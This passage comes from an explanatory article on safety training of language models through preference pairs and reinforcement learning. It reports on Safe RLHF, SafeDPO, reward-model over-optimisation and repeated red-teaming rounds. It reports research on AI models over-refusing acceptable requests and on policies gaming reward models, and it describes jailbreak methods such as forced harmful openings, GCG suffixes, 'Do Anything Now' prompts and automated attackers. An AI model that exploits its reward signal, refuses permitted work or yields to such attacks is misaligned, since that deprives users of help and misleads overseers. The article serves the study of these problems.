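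### Imitating the best of several samples

Rejection sampling fine-tuning is a simpler alternative. The developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, keeps the best one and trains the policy to imitate it. Meta used this method for early versions of its Llama 2 chat model before adding reinforcement learning.

Suppose again that 30% of responses to a prompt are harmful and that the reward model always scores safe responses higher. If the developer draws four responses, the highest-scoring one is harmful only when all four are, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If 90% of responses are harmful, all four are harmful 66% of the time, and the policy then learns to imitate a harmful response. The developer can avoid this by discarding prompts for which no response is good enough, but that requires a way to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, which an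 ordinary reward model does not provide.

The method directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so it avoids the failure that Razin and colleagues found in DPO. But it makes less use of the labels, because the update ignores rejected responses, whether they narrowly lost or were dangerous. They become rarer only because the chosen ones become more common.

### Putting a limit on harm

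In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues use their separate labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model, *c*(*y*), for harm. In the cost model's training pairs, *w* stands for the more harmful response, so a higher cost means more harm. The loss has two parts:

- comparison: −log σ(*c*(*w*) − *c*(*l*))
- safety: −log σ(*s*(*w*) × *c*(*w*)) − log σ(*s*(*l*) × *c*(*l*))

The sign *s*(*y*) is +1 if labellers marked the response unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The comparison part is the Bradley-Terry loss, which ranks the responses. The safety part is low when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. In effect, it compares each response with an imaginary one with a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

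In the signature example, the tracing instructions and the suggestion to practise are both unsafe. If their costs are 4 and 1, the comparison part is 0.05 and the safety part is 0.33. Lowering both costs by 3 leaves the comparison part unchanged but raises the safety part to 2.44, because the suggestion to practise now has a negative cost. The safety part therefore sets the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone don't determine.

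Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary preference model on the first round's harm comparisons. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but was right about whether a response was safe only 55.4% of the time. The first-round cost model scored 74.5% and 95.6% on the same two measures.

The policy should be as helpful as possible without producing any response whose cost is above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every response meets this limit, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two.

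To enforce the limit, they trained the policy to maximise *r*(*y*) − λ*c*(*y*), together with the usual drift penalty. The multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness, and it changes during training:

new log λ = old log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit).

The learning rate α, which was 0.01 in the first round, controls how fast λ changes. If λ is 1, it rises to 1.02 when the average cost is two points above the limit and falls to 0.98 when the average cost is two points below. These changes add up over hundreds of updates.

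Suppose the tracing instructions have a reward of 2 and a cost of 4, while the appeal advice has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. When λ is zero, the instructions score higher, 2 to 1. Once λ exceeds one seventh, the appeal advice scores higher. When the average cost drops below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again, which reduces the pressure to refuse everything.

A limit on average cost permits individual harmful outputs. If 80 of 100 responses have a cost of −5 and the other 20 have a cost of 20, the average is zero and the policy meets the first round's limit, even though a fifth of its responses are seriously harmful. The stricter limit of −3 would still allow four such responses in 100 if the rest had a cost of −4. A policy can also offset harmful responses by lowering the cost of its safe ones.

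Several later projects try to close this gap. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a measure that gives extra weight to rare but severe outcomes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole range of costs and aims for a policy less likely than the reference model to produce high-cost responses.

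*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict limit on every response. It gives unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, which makes the exponential in the RLHF solution zero, so the probability of an unsafe response is also zero. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

Kim and colleagues apply a version of DPO to edited helpfulness pairs. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the preference labels. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. Of the six pairs from the signature example, these rules drop one, swap three and leave two unchanged. To push safe and unsafe responses further apart, they also add a margin to the loss. The method needs a safe-or-unsafe label for each response but no cost model.

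The probability is zero only in the ideal solution, which a network trained on a limited number of pairs can approach but not reach. Dropping pairs can also discard much of the training data early on, when both responses are often unsafe, as they were in the first round of Safe RLHF.

### Where in a response the change sits

The formulas treat a response as a single unit, but a model writes it one token at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured where in a response safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities. Using harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, they compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the same models before chat training. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

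Forcing a model's responses to begin with a refusal can make it look safe even without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its responses had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When chat models were instead forced to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. Developers had trained these chat models with a mixture of imitation and preference learning, so the experiment does not show how much of the pattern came from preference pairs.

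*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) suggests that preference training by itself tends to change the early tokens of a response more than the later ones. Young shows mathematically that how strongly RLHF pushes on each token depends on how much the choice of that token affects the expected harm of the finished response. If every likely continuation of "I can't help with that" is equally safe, the later tokens don't affect harm. Young proves that the push against harm on those tokens is then exactly zero, so they stay close to the reference model. In this account, more data or longer training would not help, because the objective gives no reason to change them.

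Whether a response is harmful is not always determined so early. When red-teamers asked Dai and colleagues' first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, its response began with a refusal but went on to describe suitable weapons. Later tokens affect harm in such cases. Young's more general result covers them because it limits how strongly training pushes on a token according to how much of the variation in harm that token explains.

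Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation for supervised fine-tuning and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict how it will continue, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens. Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5, which they argue is high for ordinary prose. At that level, the bound in their proof is too loose to rule out large changes later in the response. The measurements are therefore consistent with the explanation but do not confirm the theorem.

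The pairs themselves may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the information separating preferred from rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on a different kind of example, responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This changed the model's probabilities at later points in harmful answers and often made it more resistant to attacks. Young's analysis explains why, since such examples reward the model for recovering at positions that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

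Researchers still describe the safety training of current models as shallow, but newer methods spread the change differently across a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and record a decision before it answers. The change then falls mostly in the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model's reasoning about safety, reports a large change throughout responses to risky prompts and little change on general ones. Both training designs differ from ordinary preference pairs, and a change that extends further into a response does not necessarily make the model safer.

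Other researchers have looked for the change inside the network. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) measured how DPO shifted the activity of individual neurons, the network's basic computing units. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of the neurons examined shifted away from toxicity and the rest shifted towards it, so the overall reduction was the net result of opposing changes. Work on refusal suggests a more concentrated mechanism. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that attribute safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, or attribute more than 90% of the effect to as few as 5% of neurons. These findings may be compatible, because toxic language and refusal are different behaviours, and a neuron can shift without affecting the output much.

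### When a model learns the two responses unequally

DPO can also fit its training pairs well without making the model much safer on new prompts. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this overfitting to an imbalance within the pairs. They argue that a model often understands one response better than the other, and so learns to produce or avoid particular texts instead of learning what makes a response safer.

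They measure this grasp with a form of mutual information:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *H*(*y*) − *H*(*y*|*x*).

*H*(*y*) is the model's average uncertainty about each next token when it does not see the prompt *x*, and *H*(*y*|*x*) is its uncertainty when it does. A large difference means the prompt makes the response much easier to predict. In the two models examined, the difference on unsafe prompts tended to be larger for the safe responses, which are often cautious and formulaic. On safe prompts, it tended to be larger for the rejected responses.

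To test whether the imbalance matters, Zhao and colleagues split 20,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset at the median gap in mutual information, giving a balanced half and an unbalanced half. They trained copies of the same model with DPO on each half. The copies trained on the unbalanced half separated preferred from rejected responses more widely during training but did worse on safety tests. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the balanced half scored 1.28 percentage points higher for safety on one set of harmful requests, and 4 points higher on another, than its counterpart trained on the unbalanced half. These results are consistent with the imbalance reducing safety, but the two halves may also have differed in length, topic or difficulty, so the experiment does not establish that the imbalance was the cause.

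Their remedy, Balanced DPO, multiplies each response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight:

weight of *w* = 2*I*(*x*, *l*)^α / [*I*(*x*, *w*)^α + *I*(*x*, *l*)^α],

with *w* and *l* exchanged for the weight of the rejected response. Here α sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers chose 1.5. If the preferred response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight is 0.52 and the other's is 1.48. A further scaling factor keeps the overall size of each update close to that of ordinary DPO.

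Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, responded safely to 84.0% of one set of harmful requests after ordinary DPO and 92.0% after Balanced DPO. The rate was 85.3% with only Balanced DPO's weights and 86.6% with only its scaling factor. Most of the gain required using both, so it is hard to credit the improvement to better balance alone. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three models, all with about 7 billion parameters.

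## What theory and simulation predict for repeated rounds

Training moves the policy away from the responses on which the reward model is reliable. Developers therefore repeat the cycle of collecting preference pairs and training, instead of training on one large set until the harm rate stops falling. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from mathematics and simulated labellers, since measuring it with people would take very many labels.

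### Why a reward model goes out of date

Suppose a reward model was trained on pairs of short responses in which the safer one usually began with an apology. The policy then starts giving long answers that apologise and then comply. The training pairs include no answers like these, so the reward model's score for them is an extrapolation. If that score is too high, reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.

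Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that a fixed set of preference pairs is unlikely to cover the responses of a well-trained policy. They cite Anthropic's 2022 training curves, in which the trained policy was, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely as the initial model to give the responses it gave. Small changes can add up to a difference this large. In a 200-token response, making each token 13% more likely is enough.

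*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that after the first policy update, even unlimited preference pairs from the original model may not lead to the best policy. The paper proposes retraining the reward model with more weight on the old pairs that resemble the current policy's output. This needs no new labels, but it cannot help with kinds of responses that the original model never gave.

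Bai and colleagues found that good responses are harder to rank. Their final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the responses came from the earliest model, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked the responses from several samples, and 67% when the responses came from the weekly rounds. The training data also contained few high-scoring responses. The researchers expected repeated rounds to fill this gap, because each new policy would give people better responses to compare.

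Researchers mixed the new pairs with the old ones and trained a new policy in each round. They were concerned that reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a policy gives, which makes new pairs less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

### Anthropic's split-data test

Bai and colleagues also looked for the point at which over-optimisation begins. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies to raise the first model's score and used the second model only to check the results. Both scores should rise if a policy is really improving, but only the first should rise if the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to the first model.

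The two scores agreed until training had used about 150,000 samples. After that, the first reward model scored the policy higher than the second did, and the gap grew. In repeated tests with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were harder to exploit.

After the two scores diverge, the second can keep rising more slowly than the first, so the policy did not necessarily get worse at that point. Over-optimisation could also have begun before the scores diverged, because both reward models learned from the same group of crowdworkers and may share errors. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

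Human comparisons are a better check. When crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different stages of training, they found large improvements, but these did not match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attributed much of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses. The comparison covered only helpfulness.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model to define which responses are good. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the true reward with the gold model.

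The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- picking the best of several samples: *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method. In the first curve, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

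The fall in the gold score requires proxy errors other than simple random noise, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring responses would partly select for errors that happened to be positive. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

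Larger proxies and more labels reduced over-optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. For a given amount of drift, policies trained with a drift penalty had no higher gold score than those trained without one, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

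DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same type of curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how far a given number of labels can take a policy. They prove that

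gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold rewards and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise the limit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

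Because of the logarithm, extra labels bring quickly diminishing returns. If *p* is one half, going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 5%, while going from 3,000 to 4,000 raises it by less than 2%. However, the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without information about which responses are good. Repeated rounds break this assumption because the new pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have improved. The limit therefore applies to one round with a larger dataset, and later rounds could exceed it.

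### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated the whole cycle. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds per method, and varied three decisions:

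| Decision | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs train the reward model | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all pairs | All pairs |
| Which reward model scores the policy | Latest model, several models' scores combined, or their parameters averaged | Little difference with small models |
| Where the policy starts | Supervised model, latest policy, or a blend of earlier policies | Supervised model |

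In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model still had a positive gold score at that divergence, regardless of which pairs the reward model was trained on.

Keeping all the pairs gives the reward model four times as much data by the fourth round, which probably explains part of this method's advantage. But training on only the latest pairs also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round, so fresh responses helped even without additional data.

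Restarting the policy mattered because a better reward model could not always fix a policy that had already over-optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then, their responses varied too little for further training to improve the policies much. Restarting avoids this but also discards useful progress.

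For most methods, gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment cannot show whether a tenth round would still help. The results support a prediction that gains will level off, but not a prediction of the harm rate at that point, because the gold model scored the general quality of responses to ordinary instructions.

Ye and colleagues found a larger benefit with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In each of three rounds, they also restarted the policy and retrained it on all past pairs. Their simulated labeller chose the result over that of one-off training 78% of the time. The repeated version also used the labeller to pick the best of four responses when building pairs, so the rounds may not account for the whole gain.

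### How rounds can reinforce errors

Some developers use the latest policy as the reference model for the next round, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this practice for a method closely related to DPO. If labellers rank responses consistently, each round makes the top-ranked response more likely, until the policy gives only that response. If that response is a stock refusal, the model ends up giving only that refusal.

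Preferences can also form a cycle, in which most labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when labellers weigh harm and helpfulness differently. The policy may then keep switching between responses. Chen and colleagues prove that smaller updates, a fixed reference model and responses from other sources can stabilise training. They tested the theory on probabilities over four responses per prompt, not on full language models.

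*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a failure that also involves the reward model. It treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's output. Its main assumptions are that the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates and that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point.

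A policy update then affects future reward by changing both the responses the policy gives and, through the new training data, how the reward model later scores responses. Standard methods such as PPO treat the reward model as fixed, so they ignore the effect on later scoring and push the policy towards responses that the reward model currently overrates. By the time new labels correct the error, the policy may have moved to another kind of response that the training data covers poorly. Gauthier and colleagues call this cycle "alignment collapse".

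Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing effect to each response's score. In its simplest practical form, it compares the latest two versions of the reward model:

adjusted score = new score + γ × (new score − old score).

The number γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 2 and retraining lowers one response's score from 6 to 5 while raising another's from 4 to 4.5. The adjusted scores are 3 and 5.5, so the second response now ranks higher. In effect, the method treats a falling score as a sign that the reward model still overrates the response.

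In a small simulation, standard training drifted away from the best outcome and the new method did not. But standard training largely avoided the problem when the researchers enlarged the reward model, and it came close to the best outcome when they kept all past data. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping old pairs helped. These results suggest that alignment collapse is a risk mainly for reward models that are too small or see too little past data. The assumption that there is a single lowest point failed all 81 times Gauthier and colleagues checked it, although their approximate correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the full calculation.

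The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. Their simulated labeller preferred responses to which another copy of the model assigned high probability. On 817 questions about truthfulness, a judge preferred the practical version of their method 242 times and standard training 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the simulated labeller while choosing responses beat standard training 440 to 256, but developers would not have that information. The comparison did not include the starting model or measure harm, so it does not show that standard training had made the model worse.

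### Two rounds with a partly wrong reward model

The earlier example with one safe and one harmful response can also show how errors persist. The initial policy again gives the harmful response 30% of the time, the scores are three points apart and β is 1. This time the reward model ranks the two responses backwards on 5% of prompts, and nobody corrects it. Each round uses the previous policy as its reference.

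In theory, each round still divides the odds of a harmful response by about 20 on correctly ranked prompts, but multiplies them by about 20 on the others:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm on correctly ranked prompts | 30% | 2.1% | 0.11% |
| Harm on misranked prompts | 30% | 89.6% | 99.4% |
| True harm overall | 30% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Harm as the reward model judges it | 32% | 2.5% | 0.13% |

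After the first round, for example, true harm is 0.95 × 2.1% + 0.05 × 89.6%, or about 6.5%. A third round would lower it only to 5.0%, the share of prompts that the reward model misranks, and more rounds cannot lower it further. A developer who also used the reward model as the judge would measure 0.13% harm after the second round, about one fortieth of the true rate.

The second round adds no information. Two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, because both give the same scores twice the weight they have in one round at β = 1. If the developer had kept the original model as the reference, repeating the round would have changed nothing, and true harm would have stayed at 6.5%.

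Suppose that people label new pairs on the misranked prompts after the first round, and that the retrained reward model ranks responses correctly on every prompt. The second round then only returns the harm rate on the misranked prompts from 89.6% to its original 30%. The overall harm rate falls to 1.6%, and a third round lowers it to 0.11%. Restarting from the original model would instead bring the harm rate on every prompt to 2.1% in one round.

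A misranking becomes harder to correct with each round of training. At the start, two responses sampled for a misranked prompt include one safe and one harmful answer 42% of the time. This falls to 19% after the first round and 1.1% after the second, when nearly every pair contains two harmful answers. Comparing the policy's own responses will then rarely reveal the error, but developers can still catch it by checking whether each response is safe or by adding responses from another model.

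### What simulated labellers leave out

New labels help only if the labellers recognise the harm. If they mistake dangerous chemical instructions for harmless ones, each round can repeat the error, and true harm can level off as it does in the example. A gold-model simulation cannot reveal this failure because it treats the gold model's judgement as the truth.

Simulated labellers are also more consistent than people. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. Aouad and colleagues allow for noisy labels, but the errors in their model are independent, so they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Human errors often have a common cause, such as a lack of expertise or a misunderstood guideline, and collecting more labels from the same people does not remove them.

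Human labellers may also change how they judge outputs during a project, as Anthropic's crowdworkers probably did, and new recruits may apply different standards. The gold model that replaces them in simulations applies the same standard throughout. Simulations can therefore compare ways of reusing data or restarting a policy, but they cannot predict how much human labellers will miss.

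## Harm rates recorded from one round to the next

Simulations predict large gains in the first rounds of training and smaller ones later. Several groups have run the cycle on real language models and published harm rates, so this prediction can be checked. The clearest records use the same test prompts and judge after every round. Many studies give figures only for the first and last models, which show how much the rate changed overall but not when.

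### Three rounds with human labellers

Dai and colleagues started Safe RLHF from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's first LLaMA model. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses, which would make any improvement easy to see. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

Crowdworkers labelled as harmful 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to test prompts and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The test combined prompts written for each of the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that the researchers had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The red-teaming prompts probably resemble some of the training prompts.

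Beaver-v3 became more helpful as well as less harmful, so it did not reduce harm by refusing everything. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from people's comparisons of the models' responses. Beaver-v3 gained 238 points over Alpaca-7B for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer Beaver-v3 in about 80% of comparisons for harmlessness and 89% for helpfulness. When GPT-4 made the comparisons, the gains were 268 points for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

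To compare the three rounds, the researchers trained one reward model and one cost model on data from all of them. Alpaca-7B's responses were split almost evenly across the cost model's safety boundary. The first round moved responses clearly towards the safe side, and the second removed more of the harmful ones. The third mainly made responses more helpful while keeping most of them harmless. Safe RLHF is designed to behave this way, because it puts less weight on harm once the average cost drops below its limit. So if harm levelled off in the third round, that would not show that preference pairs had stopped working.

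The training data provides a rough record of the intermediate models, since the current model wrote the responses for each round:

| Round | Model writing the responses | Prompts classed as unsolved safety problems | Unsafe responses, as a share of all responses in pairs | Pairs with two unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpaca-7B | 3,491 of 5,318 | 51% | 13,687 |
| 2 | Beaver-v1 | 1,500 of 4,893 | 30% | 6,339 |
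| 3 | Beaver-v2 | 942 of 5,550 | 11% | 1,973 |

These shares show that the model had less harm to learn from in each round than in the one before. They are not a harm rate on a fixed test, because the researchers changed the mix of prompts each time.

Harm was also concentrated in particular prompts. If each of Alpaca-7B's responses had independently had a 51% chance of being unsafe, about half of the first-round pairs would have contained one safe and one unsafe response, but only 15% did. The model tended to answer a given prompt either safely every time or harmfully every time, so drawing more samples would often not have produced both safe and unsafe answers.

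The labels also seem to have been harder to learn in later rounds. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe responses from unsafe ones fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. One likely reason is that the most obvious harm had disappeared, leaving more responses close to the boundary.

Meta also trained its Llama 2 chat models in repeated rounds over several months. Touvron and colleagues say that collecting new labels as the models improved was crucial to keeping the reward models up to date. Human raters judged the finished models on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including single questions and longer conversations. This test compared Llama 2 with other developers' models, so it does not show how harm rates changed from round to round. Meta cautioned that the test's content standards probably favoured its own models.

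### Four rounds against an automated attacker

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, gave most of the work of human red-teamers to another language model. They first trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,850 examples of ordinary helpful answers. One copy became the target, which they wanted to make safer, and another became the attacker. They also wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand and set aside 752 of them for testing.

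In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target answered them. Two reward models from the Llama 2 project scored each answer for safety and helpfulness. The target then learned to imitate answers that scored well on both, while the attacker trained on the prompts that had led to unsafe answers.

MART therefore fine-tunes on selected responses, not on preference pairs. Pairs enter the process only through the reward models, which Meta had trained on its annotators' comparisons. The safety reward model was also the main judge, and the researchers counted any response that scored below 0.5 as harmful:

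| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART's own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks written in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Human raters found a smaller overall fall on MART's own test set, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

The success rate of new attacks rose in the second round even though the target did better on both fixed tests. The fixed tests contain the same prompts every time, so a lower rate on them means the target has changed. The new attacks come from an attacker that is also learning, so their success rate depends on which model improved faster.

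A rough calculation separates the target's improvement from changes in the attacks. Between the first and second rounds, harm on MART's own test set fell by about a third. If the attacks had stayed equally strong and the target had improved as much against them, their success rate would have dropped from 29.7% to about 19.5%. It was 31.9%, which suggests that the new attacks were about 1.6 times as effective as the old ones. By the same calculation, they became another 10% more effective in the third round and about 40% less effective in the fourth. The attacker may have stopped producing new kinds of attack by then, or the target may have learned to recognise its style.

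An attacker that doesn't adapt becomes less useful much sooner. Ge and colleagues also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. These strings produced the most harmful responses in the first round, but became less effective after the target had one round of safety training. The resulting model improved only modestly on MART's test set, whose prompts are in ordinary language.

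The researchers stopped after four rounds because few attacks still succeeded and it had become hard to collect enough training data. The last improvement on their own test set was from 44 harmful responses to 36, out of 752. The target's answers are partly random, so a difference of eight could easily be due to chance.

### Loops from 2025 and 2026

More recent projects automate more of the cycle and often run many more updates. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a loop that changes the prompts but keeps the original responses and labels. It uses Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*. In each of 30 iterations, an attacker rewrites 1,024 prompts in eight ways. For each prompt, the program then picks the rewritten version *x*′ with the highest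 score on

log(π(*l*|*x*′)/π(*w*|*x*′)) − α log(π₀(*l*|*x*′)/π₀(*w*|*x*′)).

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the reference model. The first term is large when the new wording makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The second lowers the score of wordings that also work on the reference model. The researchers set α, the weight of this correction, to 0.2. Suppose a new wording makes the rejected response twice as likely as the preferred one for the current model. The score is 0.83 if the rejected response is still half as likely as the preferred one for the reference model, and 0.55 if it is twice as likely for that model too.

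The model then trains with DPO on the selected wording and the original pair of responses. Training doesn't need a judge, since the attack score comes from the model's own probabilities. But the model never learns from its own new mistakes, because the two responses stay the same.

Using Llama Guard as the judge, Wang and colleagues found that harmful responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 5.88% to 0.43%. In a separate test, GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses to 60 prompts with the original model's. The trained model's win rate peaked at 83.3% around the 25th iteration and then levelled off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started out safer, improved much less, from 1.95% to 1.34%, or from 45 harmful responses to 31 on a test set of 2,312 prompts.

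MART's second test also used 2,312 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Its final model had a harm rate of 6.9% there, higher than Mistral's rate before any of this training. But the two studies used different judges, so the rates do not show which model was safer.

Wang and colleagues also report that Mistral's false refusals rose from 20% to 40.89% on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse acceptable requests that sound dangerous. These figures may be misleading. The paper describes the test as 250 acceptable requests, but 40.89% of 250 is not a whole number. The percentage matches 184 out of 450, the size of XSTest when its 200 unsafe requests are included. If the researchers counted refusals over the full set, many of the additional refusals may have been justified.

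In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender at the same time, for up to 1,000 steps, rather than in separate rounds. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and the defender gives two responses to each version. A language model then compares the responses and the attacks, and the attacker and defender both train on the resulting preference pairs.

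The attacker tries to get either a useful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. Trying to provoke refusals gives the defender practice at answering acceptable requests that look suspicious. The attacker's goal needs to be specific because an attacker that only had to make the defender fail could win by provoking gibberish.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 31.6% before training to 4.7% afterwards on adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 25.0% to 7.4% on the same prompts, but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to play an unrestricted assistant. The share of acceptable requests that the Llama model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9% on one set but rose from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest.

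Paulus and colleagues also ran the trained attacker against both versions of the Qwen model, with ten attempts per request. At least one attempt succeeded for 55.6% of requests against the original model and 11.3% against the trained one. Both rates come from the same attacker, unlike MART's rates on new attacks, so the difference comes from the defender.

Self-MOA, the automated method for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, updates the model only after collecting about 1,000 usable pairs. Its 15 rounds therefore produced only five updates for a Qwen model and eight for one of the Gemma models. Saha and colleagues report that average safety on attack prompts improved by 41.2%, with small fluctuations between updates. That figure measures the change in an automatic harmfulness score, not in the share of harmful responses. The gain also looks large because the researchers had deliberately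 removed the models' safety training beforehand. They caution that the method may perform differently on models that still have it.

Researchers have also trained medical chat models through repeated cycles of DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a related method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The models became better at handling harmful queries, but the effect on mistaken refusals varied by model.

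*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these loops, which also chooses its own training method. A program attacks the current model in several ways, then tries different combinations of attack data and training method. It keeps an update only if the model becomes safer on a validation set and loses no more than three percentage points on two other measures, willingness to answer acceptable requests and ability to follow instructions. The training combines imitation with reinforcement learning on automatic safety judgements, so it does not use preference pairs directly.

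The researchers tested four models and published harm rates for the first and last versions of each, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Updates kept | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | X-Teaming | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 3.75% → 0% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
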